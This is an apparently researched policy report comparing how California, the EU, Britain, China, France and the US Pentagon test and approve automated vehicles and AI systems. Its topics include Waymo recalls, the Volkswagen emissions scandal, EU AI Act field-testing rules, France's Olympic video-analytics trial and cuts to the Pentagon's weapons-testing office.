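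The 25,000 miles of testing that California now requires before a company adds a new type of road would not have helped much to find the problem. Waymo had already been driving employees on freeways without a safety driver since early 2024. Even if a car drove 25,000 miles without entering a closure by mistake, the tester could conclude only that it makes that mistake less than once in about 8,300 miles. A tester should count work zones instead of miles, staging some on a track and recording how the car handles each one it meets on the road. About 300 in a row without a mistake would show an error rate below 1%.

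Waymo issued its first recall in February 2024, after two of its cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, and the software wrongly predicted which way the pickup would move. Few people writing a test specification would have thought to include this situation. In May 2025 the company recalled 1,212 cars that could run into gates and chains. In December 2025 it recalled more than 3,000 that could drive past stopped school buses. Every state prohibits this, and any test specification should cover it. The Austin school district had reported further violations after Waymo first updated the software. On 30 November 2026, Carscoops reported that Waymo had issued two more recalls on one day, one of which still had no fix.

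California's DMV may immediately suspend the permit for vehicles under an open recall of their driving system. It can also limit where and when a company operates, or how many vehicles it runs, without closing the whole service. The freeway restriction will last until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026). To get it lifted, the company submits data describing its fixes, and the department decides whether it is satisfied. The rules don't require anyone else to test the fixes.

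### How the European Union approves an automated vehicle

The EU decides more before an automated vehicle reaches the public. Its Regulation 2022/1426 on automated driving systems covers vehicles that carry people or goods in a set area, vehicles that run between fixed points, and cars that park themselves. The manufacturer applies to the approval authority of any one member state, and the other states must accept the result. Each country still decides where automated vehicles may run.

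The manufacturer first submits documents describing the system, its operational design domain and how the system responds when it reaches the edge of that domain. An audit of the company's safety management follows, covering how the company finds hazards, controls software changes and learns from incidents. The European Commission reasoned that the systems were complex enough to need more than performance requirements and tests. A track test can sample only a few dozen of the thousands of situations the vehicle will meet.

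Next, assessors examine the manufacturer's evidence that the vehicle is safe across its domain. The manufacturer proposes its own safety target, and the regulation gives one death per ten million hours of operation as a guide. Confirming that rate through driving would take about 30 million hours without a death, or more than two years of continuous driving by 1,500 vehicles, so no test before approval could do it. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from simulation and analysis, and the manufacturer must show that its simulations agree with physical tests.

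The approval authority, or a technical service acting for it, then checks the vehicle on a track and on the road. Staff stage events such as a pedestrian stepping out or a car cutting in, and observe how the vehicle handles real traffic. If the authority grants approval, the manufacturer must report serious incidents within a month and send regular reports on the vehicles' performance. Assessors in different countries could interpret these requirements differently, so European Commission staff and outside experts contributed to a guide to them (European Commission, 2025).

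The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules to begin lifting the limit of 1,500 registrations a year for each type of vehicle, starting with automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself without a driver. The amendment took effect on 24 March 2026, according to ERTICO's *New EU rules for automated valet parking*. Other driverless vehicles approved under the small-series scheme are still subject to the limit.

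An automated car that is parking may not exceed 30 km/h and must avoid every collision with people or obstacles in its path. In one test, staff place an object in up to eight positions on its route, including behind a curve, near the top of a downward ramp and in the middle of a parking space. The car must stop each time and continue once they remove the object. In other tests, something crosses the car's path from the side, or another car claims the right of way.

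The rules let the manufacturer specify the "smallest relevant object", meaning the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect. A company could in theory name a six-year-old child when toddlers also use the car park. The authority can stop this by setting the pass mark and by demanding extra scenarios from anywhere in the operational design domain. A good assessor would ask for a scenario with a crawling toddler. The right to add scenarios also makes it harder for a company to tune its software to a published list.

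The European system gives someone outside the company a real chance to fail the car before launch, which California's mileage rules do less well. It also keeps the number of vehicles small while experience with them is limited. But European authorities have seen very few of these vehicles in service, so they must rely heavily on the manufacturer's analysis. California's regulators have had millions of miles of driving to learn from, at some risk to other road users.

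### The UN regulation, Britain and China

A UN regulation adopted in June 2026 will bring a method similar to Europe's to more countries. A working party of the UN Economic Commission for Europe sent the draft to a vote, and GlobalAutoRegs (2026) records its adoption as Regulation No. 185. It covers vehicles from small four-wheelers to buses and heavy trucks. The manufacturer runs most of the tests. An approval authority or technical service audits the company and runs its own checks, and the authority decides on approval. New UN regulations normally take effect at least six months after the UN notifies member countries, so No. 185 probably won't apply before 2027. The United States is not part of this system, in which countries recognize each other's approvals.

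Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is law, but the detailed rules for most of it are not yet in place. In trials, the company supplies a trained safety driver or a remote operator who can take control. Under the full system, government assessors will examine the company's evidence, and inspectors will investigate incidents. The transport secretary will decide whether to authorise the vehicle, which must be at least as safe as a "careful and competent" human driver. That standard is higher than the average driver used in Waymo's comparison, and harder to measure because there are no separate crash statistics for careful and competent drivers. The government aimed to have the full system running in the second half of 2027, with a separate permit scheme for passenger pilots from spring 2026.

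China's national road-test rules date from 2021. A third party first checks a company's vehicle at an approved test site. The company then tests it on designated roads with its own trained safety driver. Local industry, police and transport officials jointly decide whether the tests may go ahead, and monitor them. A vehicle can carry passengers on trial after 240 hours or 1,000 kilometres of testing in the area, provided it has broken no traffic laws and caused no accidents. The distance requirement is about an eightieth of California's 50,000 miles, but a third party has already checked the Chinese vehicle. Sale to the public requires separate approval, which the industry ministry first gave in December 2025 to two models with conditional self-driving, for limited use.

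### Technical services and the diesel scandal

In Europe, the manufacturer usually chooses the technical service and pays its fees. The technical service may be a private company, such as one of Germany's TÜV firms, or part of the approval authority itself. The national authority must designate it and can withdraw the designation if its work is poor. But the technical service also depends on manufacturers for business, and one that finds it too strict can take its next model to another service or another country. The same arrangement applied to exhaust emissions tests when Volkswagen cheated on them.

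Volkswagen's diesel cars passed their emissions tests on rollers in a laboratory. The test followed a fixed pattern of speeds, which the cars' software could detect, so it turned the pollution controls fully on during the test and turned them down on the road. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University, working for a non-profit group, drove the cars in ordinary traffic with portable instruments on board. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. US regulators investigated the discrepancy, and in September 2015 the company admitted to them that it had used illegal software. The software was in about 11 million cars worldwide, about 8.5 million of them in Europe.

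Carmakers could defeat the laboratory test because it was predictable, and even an honest, unpaid tester would have got the same clean result. The technical services' fees therefore explain only part of the problem. They matter more to the failure to investigate afterwards. European researchers had known for years that diesel cars were dirtier on the road than in the laboratory, but a technical service had no reason to annoy a customer by finding out why. National authorities did little to look for cheating in cars they had approved or that their own industries made. The cheating was exposed by people whom no carmaker was paying, who drove the cars and measured their emissions. In 2017, a European Parliament inquiry criticised both the member states and the Commission for failing to act.

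The EU first changed its emissions test. From September 2017, new types of car had to pass on the road as well as in the laboratory, which made operational testing a condition of approval. A broader reform, Regulation 2018/858, took effect in September 2020. It requires countries to check cars already on the market, at least one for every 40,000 new vehicles registered in the previous year. The Commission can test vehicles itself, order recalls across the EU and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per vehicle. Authorities are also reviewed by their counterparts in other countries, and technical services are assessed more strictly and more regularly.

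The Commission's 2016 proposal also aimed to cut the financial link between manufacturers and technical services, but manufacturers still generally pay them. The reform relies instead on the risk that someone else will test the car later. This is a good deterrent for emissions, since a government laboratory can buy a car and measure its exhaust in a few days. Automated vehicles are much harder to check because the laboratory would need access to the vehicle's software and records, and might have to drive for months before encountering a situation that caused trouble elsewhere, such as a tow truck, a school bus or a closed lane.

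## Testing on the public before sale: the EU AI Act and France's video surveillance trial

The EU's AI Act applies the same testing rules to products as varied as medical devices, exam-marking software and programs that rank job applicants. Vendors must test a high-risk system before selling it, but often they can do so without trying it on anyone. Since August 2026 the Act has also let them test unfinished systems on the public under certain conditions. France had already run a trial on the public under its own law, using software that scanned crowds around the Paris Olympics for signs of danger.

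### What the AI Act requires and what it permits

Under Article 9 of the Act, the vendor of a high-risk system must set measures and thresholds that suit the system's purpose, then test the system against them. A company that sells recruitment software could comply by running it on last year's applications and comparing its ranking with the recruiters' choices. This benchmark test would not show whether recruiters trust the ranking too much, which may matter more to the applicants.

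A vendor that wants a field test can join a regulatory sandbox, where a national authority supervises the development and testing of a new system under an agreed plan, or test outside a sandbox under Article 60. Neither kind of test counts as putting the product on the market, so the vendor can try out a system that isn't yet ready for sale.

### The conditions in Article 60

The vendor runs the test, alone or with a future customer. The EU AI Act doesn't require an independent tester, but the people who oversee the test must be suitably qualified and have enough authority to do so.

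First the vendor sends a test plan to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the vendor may treat the plan as approved, provided national law recognises approval by silence. This spares small companies a long wait, but a vendor could start testing on the public before any official has read the plan. Some authorities may well be slow. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, cites delays in setting up national authorities as one reason for postponing other duties.

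The vendor must also register the test in an EU database. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 9 Information to be submitted upon the registration* reproduces the list of required details, starting with an identification number and the vendor's contact details. Tests for policing, migration and border control go into a secure section that the public can't see. Article 71 limits access to the other entries to the authorities and the Commission unless the vendor agrees to publication, so people usually can't look up whether a company is testing AI in their city.

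A test may last up to six months. The vendor can extend the test by another six months without fresh approval if it notifies the authority and explains why. A camera test would therefore need the extension to cover both summer and winter.

Participants must give informed consent. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions* sets out what the vendor must tell them beforehand, including the purpose of the test and any inconvenience it may cause. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and have their data deleted. A vendor can ask job applicants for consent one by one, but can hardly do the same with everyone who passes a camera in a shopping street. The Act defines a subject as somebody who "participates" in the test, and it is unclear whether walking past a camera counts as participating.

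Law enforcement tests don't need consent if asking for it would make the test impossible. The test and its outcome must have no negative effect on the people involved, and the tester must delete their personal data afterwards. Suppose a vendor and a police force test software that searches mugshots for a face from a shop's video. Questioning somebody because of a match would affect that person, so officers apparently couldn't act on the matches. The test could measure how the software performs but not what officers do with its results. Because the data must be deleted, nobody could rerun the test on a later version of the software, the way British testers did with their street video. The exception doesn't lift the Act's bans, which cover most live face matching by police in public places.

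It must also be possible to reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. For instance, a recruiter can reconsider a rejected application. The condition offers less protection when a system fails to flag something, because nobody knows there is anything to reverse.

If a serious incident occurs, the vendor must report it and fix the problem at once, or else suspend or end the test. The authority can demand information and inspect the test without warning. The vendor is liable for any damage under ordinary liability laws. The vendor must also tell the authority the final outcome, but Article 60 doesn't require it to publish the results, so a customer may never hear of a test that went badly.

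### What changed in 2026

The Commission proposed amendments on 19 November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*), and the final version took effect on 27 July 2026 (*Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026, a page by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS). Article 60 originally covered only a list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment, education and policing. It now also covers AI in many regulated products, including medical devices, though the separate rules on clinical studies still apply.

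For vehicles, aircraft and machinery, a new Article 60a lets each country decide whether to allow field tests. A country that allows them must adopt its own framework, and the vendor and the authority must explicitly agree on the test plan. Article 60a copies most of Article 60's conditions but doesn't require tests to be registered or their outcomes to be reversible. Omitting reversibility makes sense, since the effects of a lorry failing to brake can't be undone. It is less clear why Article 60a doesn't require registration for a test of an automated lorry when Article 60 requires it for a test of recruitment software.

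The amendments also changed the dates. Article 60 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*. The duty to test under Article 9 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. For 16 months, vendors may therefore test on the public without any duty under the Act to test. Systems already on sale when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amendments also gave countries an extra year, until 2 August 2027, to open their sandboxes.

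By the start of December 2026, the Commission did not appear to have adopted its act on what test plans must contain. The European Commission's draft *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025) deals with sandboxes. It is also unconfirmed whether any vendor has yet run a test under Article 60. The register is closed to the public, so outsiders would probably learn of a test only if the vendor or the authority announced it.

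### France's law of 2023

The French railway company SNCF has about 70,000 cameras and only a few dozen people to watch them, so software that picks out the few pictures worth looking at is attractive. Several French cities had bought such software before any law clearly allowed its use. The data protection authority, CNIL, and the Council of State, which advises the government on bills, both concluded that only Parliament could authorise it.

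The French parliament authorised the trial in Article 10 of a law of 19 May 2023 on the Paris Games. Until 31 March 2025, police, transport operators and fire services could use AI software to analyse live video at large events that faced a particular risk of terrorism or serious injury. A decree listed eight things the software could look for, such as abandoned objects and people in forbidden zones. The law banned face recognition. The software could only raise an alert, and a person had to decide what to do about it. The local prefect, who represents the state, had to authorise each use, for a month at most. Passers-by had no right to object to the processing of their images, so the trial ran without the consent that Article 60 of the EU AI Act normally requires.

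The law also required a test phase in conditions "analogous" to those of authorised use, which is close to Washington's "operational conditions". *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), the report by the trial's evaluation committee (Comité d'évaluation), describes two stages of testing. The national metrology laboratory first benchmarked five competing products on footage prepared by the interior ministry, and the results helped the state choose the suppliers. At each site, staff and the supplier then calibrated the software by drawing the zone to watch on each camera's picture and setting thresholds, such as the number of people that counts as a crowd.

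### The suppliers and the sites

The state split the contract into three regions and a separate lot for public transport. To get several products tested, it barred any company from taking first place in more than one region. Wintics came first for the Paris region and for transport, Videtics for the south-east and ChapsVision for most of the rest of the country. The plan failed because Cannes was the only place outside the Paris region to take part. Wintics supplied the Paris police, SNCF and the Paris transport operator RATP, Videtics supplied Cannes, and ChapsVision's software was never used.

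The law had another unintended effect on competition. RATP and SNCF cancelled field tests planned for 2024 under a European research programme, partly because they could now use only products chosen by the state. The programme's software went into the Lisbon, Genoa and Barcelona metros instead.

Live use began in April 2024 at a Black Eyed Peas concert. By the end of the year the operators had used the software at 33 events, in about 70 places and on about 800 cameras. The bill by early January 2025 was roughly €880,000, or about €1,100 a camera.

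During the Games, so many police, soldiers and volunteers were on the ground that the software had little to add, and the Comité d'évaluation found it more useful at ordinary events. The Paris police usually connected fewer than ten cameras at a site. SNCF sent alerts to its usual video operators on their usual screens, as an operational test should. RATP put its operators in a separate room because the control room had no space for more screens. They checked each alert and phoned the control room if it looked serious, so the trial didn't show how controllers would cope with the alerts on top of their normal work.

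The ban on using the software outside large events made calibration difficult. SNCF had nearly two weeks to calibrate it before its first events. Cannes had four days before its film festival, because an official representing the interior ministry had to be present. The software also couldn't learn from the footage it processed, so if it confused two kinds of object at the start, it would keep doing so.

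### The committee and its data

The law required an evaluation, and a decree assigned it to a committee with an independent chair. Thirteen members came from outside the trial, including four members of Parliament, experts nominated by CNIL and the Academy of Technologies, and a mayor whose town wasn't taking part. Another ten represented services that used the software or had an interest in it, among them the police, SNCF and RATP. The official who ran the trial's steering committee also sat in this second group. The decree provided for a separate opinion from the users on technical performance, but both groups approved a single text, so readers can't tell whether the independent members would have been harsher on their own.

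The committee began work in February 2024, after the state had chosen the suppliers and written the technical requirements. It settled its evaluation method on 25 July, the day before the Olympic opening ceremony. Members visited control rooms and interviewed operators, but the Paris police didn't tell them in time about some of the sites, including Versailles.

The committee depended on the operators for figures, and each operator had devised its own measures. The operators could count false alerts, because staff looked at every alert. They rarely counted the events that the software missed, which would have required people to watch the same video. The committee asked several times for checks on a sample, but only some operators did them, and only occasionally. SNCF compared the software's alerts with its incident records and found no missed events of the relevant kinds on the cameras in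 use. This is weak evidence if staff also failed to notice the events that the software missed.

One visit, to the rowing venue in Vaires-sur-Marne, shows how easily the operators could have done more. The software had spotted two police patrols in a closed area, but nobody had checked whether it had missed any others until the committee asked. There had been only two. This was a good result, but a system that misses half of all intruders would still detect both patrols a quarter of the time.

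The committee had wanted staff to stage events, such as leaving a bag on a platform or walking into a forbidden zone. Fifty staged intrusions would have taken perhaps a day and produced a usable detection rate, which months of filming the public did not produce.

### Findings for each kind of event

The software's results varied a good deal by type of event. The table gives the results and shows whether the state's call for bids required suppliers to detect each type or left it optional.

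| Event | In the call for bids | How well detection worked |
|---|---|---|
| Person or vehicle in a forbidden zone | Required | Broadly satisfactory |
| Overcrowding | Required | Broadly satisfactory |
| Moving against the permitted direction | Not listed | Broadly satisfactory |
| Crowd surge | Required | Uncertain |
| Abandoned object | Optional | Uneven |
| Firearm | Optional | Uneven |
| Fire | Optional | Very unsatisfactory |
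| Person on the ground after a fall | Optional | Very unsatisfactory |

The products did not detect any of the four optional kinds well. The state had judged from the bidders' paperwork how many of them each product could detect. Some are also harder to detect, since an abandoned bag looks much the same as one whose owner is standing next to it.

The Paris police tried fall detection during calibration but never used it live, because the software couldn't distinguish a person lying down from any other object of about the same size and raised too many false alerts.

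Even where detection worked, staff seldom acted on it, and the Comité d'évaluation describes the number of resulting interventions as residual. SNCF issued one fine, to a person who had entered a closed tunnel, and an alert about somebody on the Eurostar tracks at the Gare du Nord led to an arrest. RATP issued no fines after alerts, and the Cannes police made no arrests. Some alerts, such as warnings about overcrowding, can help without anyone being fined. The committee judged the software's usefulness limited but real, and greatest for detecting entry into forbidden zones and movement in the wrong direction. It also concluded that the trial had not infringed public freedoms, although the public had been poorly informed.

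### Did the trial need the public?

Supporters of field trials argue that they reveal faults a laboratory would miss, and the French results partly support this. A laboratory could not have shown that the software is almost redundant when many police are present, or that results depend heavily on the days spent calibrating each camera. Officials learn from such trials too. *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (2026) counts sandboxes and real-world testing among the tools the AI Act gives regulators for learning about the technology, a change from simply enforcing rules.

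But the police could have found the fault in fall detection by having a volunteer lie down next to a few suitcases in a car park. They could have staged tests for fires and abandoned bags too. The case for testing on the public is weak for events that a few employees can act out, but strong for crowd surges and overcrowding, which are hard to stage safely, and for measuring how often ordinary life sets off false alerts.

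Critics doubted from the start that the trial was an experiment. The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net (2023) told members of Parliament that the bill would legalise the deployment of algorithmic surveillance under the label of an experiment. The think tank Renaissance Numérique (2023) called it a "pseudo-experiment". The national human rights commission (CNCDH), in its *Avis sur la surveillance de l'espace public* (2024), described it as a new stage in a build-up of public surveillance that began with a law of 1995. CNCDH also warned that people tend to follow a computer's alerts, so the officer meant to control the machine may end up carrying out its suggestions.

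The law did not specify what result would end the trial. This made the critics' case easier to make, because a trial is less convincing when nobody has decided beforehand what would count as failure. The committee treated the decision to stop the system, extend it or make it permanent as a political one outside its remit.

### How Parliament handled the extension

Some deputies foresaw the problem in March 2023. Léo Walter wanted the trial to end on 1 January 2025 and said he was used to seeing experiments extended to everyone without systematic evaluation (Assemblée nationale, *Première séance du jeudi 23 mars 2023*, 2023). The day before, Sandra Regol had said that she put the word "experiment" in several sets of quotation marks (Assemblée nationale, *Deuxième séance du mercredi 22 mars 2023*, 2023). In committee, deputies adopted a proposal by Regol and others to publish the evaluation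 online (Belluco, Regol and colleagues, *Amendement no CL201*, 2023). Regol later joined the evaluation committee. Parliament chose a shorter trial than the Council of State had advised.

After the report came out in January 2025, two senators, Dumont and de La Gontrie (2025), gave the Sénat's law committee a more favourable review of the trial in *Bilan de la mise en œuvre de la loi*. According to the Sénat's summary, the results were too limited and patchy to justify either keeping the system or abandoning it, and there were several reasons to extend the trial, including unanimous praise from the services that had used the software.

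This is a reasonable reading of thin evidence, but it gives operators an incentive not to count missed events. Operators who had not counted them were among those who benefited from the lack of data. A further trial would have been easier to defend if Parliament had made it conditional on staged tests and a published miss rate.

In March 2025 Parliament voted for a transport security law that would have extended the trial until March 2027. The Constitutional Council struck out the extension on 24 April on procedural grounds, because it had too little to do with the original bill, and did not rule on the surveillance itself. The trial had already expired on schedule on 31 March, as a study for the Assemblée nationale confirms.

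Soon afterwards, a report for the Assemblée nationale on a bill for the 2030 Winter Games discussed running the trial there. It is unconfirmed whether the trial has resumed, or on what terms. Another bill would allow similar software in shops. Its rapporteur, writing for the Assemblée nationale, accepts that people have legitimate worries about private companies adopting the software too quickly, and proposes to include the safeguards of the 2023 law. He presents the plan as a continuation of what was done for the 2024 and 2030 Games. Parliament first allowed the software to protect crowds from terrorism and serious injury, whereas this bill would use it to protect shopkeepers' property.

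## When the government tests what it will use: weapons and federal agencies

The committee that evaluated the French trial had to rely on police and transport operators for its figures. The US Congress tried to prevent that kind of dependence in weapons testing in 1983, when it created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation at the Pentagon. According to the campaign group POGO, soldiers had previously received weapons without adequate testing, including the M16 rifle, which failed in combat.

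Each armed service has a test agency, separate from the office that buys the weapon, which runs the tests with ordinary troops operating the weapon. The Director approves the test plan and judges the results. Under the U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, the President chooses a civilian for the post, with the Senate's consent and without regard to political affiliation. The Director can take a concern to the Secretary of Defense without any other official's approval. The President can dismiss the Director but must give both houses of Congress the reasons.

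### What section 4171 requires

A major weapon normally goes first into low-rate initial production, in which the factory builds a limited number, some for testing. Section 4171 of Title 10 sets the requirements for moving to full production.

The Director must approve the test plan and its budget in writing, and decides how many of the new weapons the Pentagon will buy for the test. Otherwise, a programme office that was behind schedule might supply too few weapons for a useful test.

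After the test, the Director reports on whether it was adequate and whether the results confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The report goes to the Secretary, two under secretaries and the defence committees of Congress. The U.S. Code's *Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs* requires the committees' copy to have "precisely the same content" as the Secretary's. The Secretary may attach comments but can't edit the report. The Pentagon can't make its final decision on full production until the committees have received the report.

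Under the section, the manufacturer's staff may not help conduct the test except in the roles they will have in combat, so engineers who will repair a drone at the front can also repair it during the test. A company that helped develop, build or test the weapon may not help set the criteria for collecting data, assessing performance or evaluating the results, unless its only involvement was testing for the federal government.

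The Director also may not hire a company to advise on the test of a weapon that the company worked on, but can waive this rule in writing if there are sufficient safeguards for impartiality. The Pentagon's inspector general reviews each waiver. The section has no waiver for the ban on vendors setting criteria. That ban may be the most valuable, because a vendor that decides what to measure can get a flattering result without taking part in the test.

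The programme pays for its own test, so the test doesn't have to compete with other programmes for money. But this also gives the programme's managers a reason to want a small test. The main safeguard against that is the Director's power to reject the planned funding.

Section 4171 sets no pass mark, so the Secretary can approve full production of a weapon that the Director has called ineffective, provided the committees have the report. Congress then decides whether to keep funding it. The Pentagon can also send a weapon to the troops before the final decision, in which case the Director must report as soon as practicable. Low-rate production can go on for years. Lockheed Martin had delivered nearly 1,000 F-35 fighters by the time the plane entered full-rate production in March 2024.

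### How the Pentagon's manual applies this to AI

The Director's office issued its manual on testing military AI in December 2024. Under the manual, the Department of Defense divides a system's data into four sets. Developers train the model on the first set and tune it on the second. They share the third with the testers, so that both sides measure performance the same way. The testers keep the fourth, the independent test set, to themselves, and nothing in it may appear in the other three. The independent test set should grow over time to cover more of the conditions the system will meet.

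The programme manager must give testers access to the training data and the model's technical specifications, and the testers help write those rights into the contract. The testers can then see which conditions the developers neglected, such as snow or night-time pictures, and test the system in them. A police force buying face matching software rarely has such access, as South Wales Police found with NEC.

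The manual also requires testers to evaluate the operator and the system together. Suppose a program labels vehicles on drone video as hostile or friendly. A benchmark test would count the correct labels. Under the manual, testers must also find out how well operators can predict and interpret what the program does, how the work affects them, and whether the instructions they get are good enough. The test should reveal if an operator approves every label and so adds nothing to the program's accuracy.

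Testing continues after the system enters service. Testers must make it possible to detect drift in the data and must support ways to handle a system that starts to fail, such as sending automatic alerts, shutting it off, or going back to an earlier version.

The manual's biggest gap is that it excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The department said it would extend the manual to cover them once test methods had matured, but whether it has done so is unconfirmed. The exclusion was easier to defend in 2024 than it is now that language models can carry out long tasks with little supervision. Section 4171 still applies to these systems, so a major weapon containing a language model would need an operational test, but its testers would have no procedure in the manual to follow.

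### The cuts of May 2025

The Director's office lost most of its staff less than six months after it issued the manual. On 27 May 2025 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered it to keep only 30 civilian posts and 15 military ones. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) says an internal review found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. It puts the savings at more than $300 million a year. Hegseth also ended all contractor support within seven days and put the office's senior civilian leaders on leave.

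He appointed Carroll Quade, the Navy's deputy for testing, to perform the Director's duties. Quade was still performing them, without the full title, when he signed DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) the following March.

One argument for a smaller office is that the services already have their own test agencies. The Pentagon said the decision "returns DOT&E to its statutory intent as an oversight body", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* (2025). But the service test agencies can't fully replace the Director because they belong to the services that want the weapons. Another argument is that troops may have to fight with an old weapon while testers examine its replacement. In November 2025, Hegseth said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." But fielding a weapon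 that nobody has tested properly also creates operational risk, because it may fail in battle.

The Secretary's memo may not give all the reasons for the cut. *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) cites unnamed sources who said that the cut was at least partly triggered by the office's plans to oversee tests of Golden Dome, the President's planned missile defence system. The memo doesn't mention Golden Dome.

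The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the reorganisation for the Senate's armed services committee. The table gives the authorised civilian posts listed in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026).

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
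| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Other counts of the office's staff before the cut differ. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* cites GAO's briefing for a figure of 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled. It is unclear why that is higher than the total in GAO's table. Defense News' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) put the staff at 94, including military personnel. By any of these counts, the office lost more than half its people.

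The number of programmes it oversees also fell, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. In the four years before the cut, the number had stayed between 237 and 266. The staff cut doesn't explain the whole drop. Some programmes had finished testing, and the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others. The office also decided that some no longer needed oversight, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). GAO's published tables don't divide the removals by cause, so they don't show how many programmes the office dropped for lack of staff.

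Each person has more to do even though the list of programmes is shorter. The four warfare areas had 62 posts for 265 programmes before the cut, or about four programmes per post. By January 2026 they had 28 posts for 173 programmes, or about six.

The Pentagon's public list is shorter than GAO's count, perhaps because it leaves out classified programmes. The list fell from 251 programmes to 152, according to Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing* (2025). The XM7, the Army's new rifle, was one of the programmes that lost operational test oversight. Congress had created the testing office partly because of an earlier Army rifle, the M16.

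### What GAO found in June 2026

The office's remaining analysts told GAO that they had more programmes to follow, some in fields they didn't know well. They feared that weapons with undocumented shortcomings could reach troops. They also lost access to test data for about two months, because the contractor that stored it, the Institute for Defense Analyses, had to stop work. Having fewer secure rooms made classified programmes harder to oversee.

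Most of this evidence comes from interviews with people whose colleagues had just lost their jobs. They may have been inclined to see the worst, but they are also the people best placed to know. Defense News pointed out that GAO described a risk and didn't identify any weapon that had reached troops with an undetected fault. That is not very reassuring, because the office that would normally find such a fault has shrunk.

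The cut also removed the office's senior deputies, who had ranked roughly with a two-star general. That rank helped when they had to tell a service that its test plan was inadequate. More junior officials took over the deputies' work on top of their own. In a letter, Senator Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, quote GAO's view that the deputies had also kept the office running through changes of administration (Senator Warren's office, 2026).

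GAO asked Congress to consider whether to require oversight of more kinds of programme, whether the Director has enough authority over staffing, and whether the Pentagon needs its own store of test data. It made no formal recommendations. Congress had ordered the office to report on the effects of the cuts, and that report was overdue in May 2026.

### Which programmes avoid the operational test

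Section 4171 stops full production only for major weapon systems, their designated major subprograms and parts of the ballistic missile defence system. This restriction doesn't cover smaller weapons or programmes in the "middle tier of acquisition", a faster route for prototypes and for equipment that the services can field quickly. The Director may oversee a middle-tier programme, but in February 2026 only 15 of roughly 110 were on the oversight list, although Congress had provided $10.6 million in 2024 to expand that work. The office's analysts told GAO that the services could use the route to avoid operational testing.

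In a December 2025 defence act, Congress protected the Director's office and also created a larger exemption. The act required the Secretary to request enough money for the Director to do the job. It also barred the Secretary, until the end of September 2027, from cutting seven named test activities, including the cyber assessment programme, unless Congress first received a plan and 30 days had passed.

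Section 218 of the same act creates an "alternative test and evaluation pathway". Programmes on it are exempt from the operational test in section 4171. The service's testers write a single strategy for all testing and collect data continuously from prototypes and equipment already in use. The Director has unrestricted access to the raw data and reports on whether it shows that the system works, but can't demand a particular test or insist on approving a plan first.

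The pathway covers any programme that the Secretary designates once the Pentagon has issued guidance, as well as programmes "relating to software and covered hardware" that began on or after 18 December 2025. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, the section gives certain software programmes access to the pathway but doesn't guarantee it. However, the definition seems to include new software programmes automatically. The guidance was due in June 2026, but it is unconfirmed whether the Pentagon has issued it.

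If the broader reading is right, most new military AI will never have to undergo the operational test in section 4171, because most of it is software. The contractor rules would also weaken, because the ban on involving the contractor's staff applies to the test "required under subsection (a)" and so seems not to cover a programme that doesn't have to hold that test. The pathway also accepts data from the contractor's own tests, with independent validation only "if needed".

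Continuous testing suits software better than one large test. A program that changes every month will soon differ from the version troops tested in a desert exercise, and a Director who sees all the data may notice a decline in performance sooner. Congress could have gained these benefits while keeping the contractor ban. It could also have let the Director order a field test when the data looked doubtful.

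| Programme | Operational test before full production? | Director's role |
|---|---|---|
| Major weapon system | Yes | Approves the plan and reports to Congress |
| Smaller weapon | Not under section 4171 | Only if the Director takes it on |
| Middle tier of acquisition | Not under section 4171 | Only if the Director takes it on |
| Alternative pathway, including new software | No | Evaluates data, if on the oversight list; can't require a plan |

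Both houses addressed the subject again in their defence bills for 2027. The Senate bill's contents list, as shown on Bill Sponsor, includes a section on "improving the requirement" for the alternative pathway, and the House bill's includes one on the Director's deputies. Whether either became law is unconfirmed.

### The missing annual reports

The Director's annual report has long let outsiders read about weapons that didn't work. On 30 July 2026 the office removed the links to 25 years of these reports from its website. The Pentagon called this "a proactive measure" to strengthen operational security, according to POGO. The files were still on the site on 17 August for anyone who knew the addresses, and POGO has since posted its own links to them.

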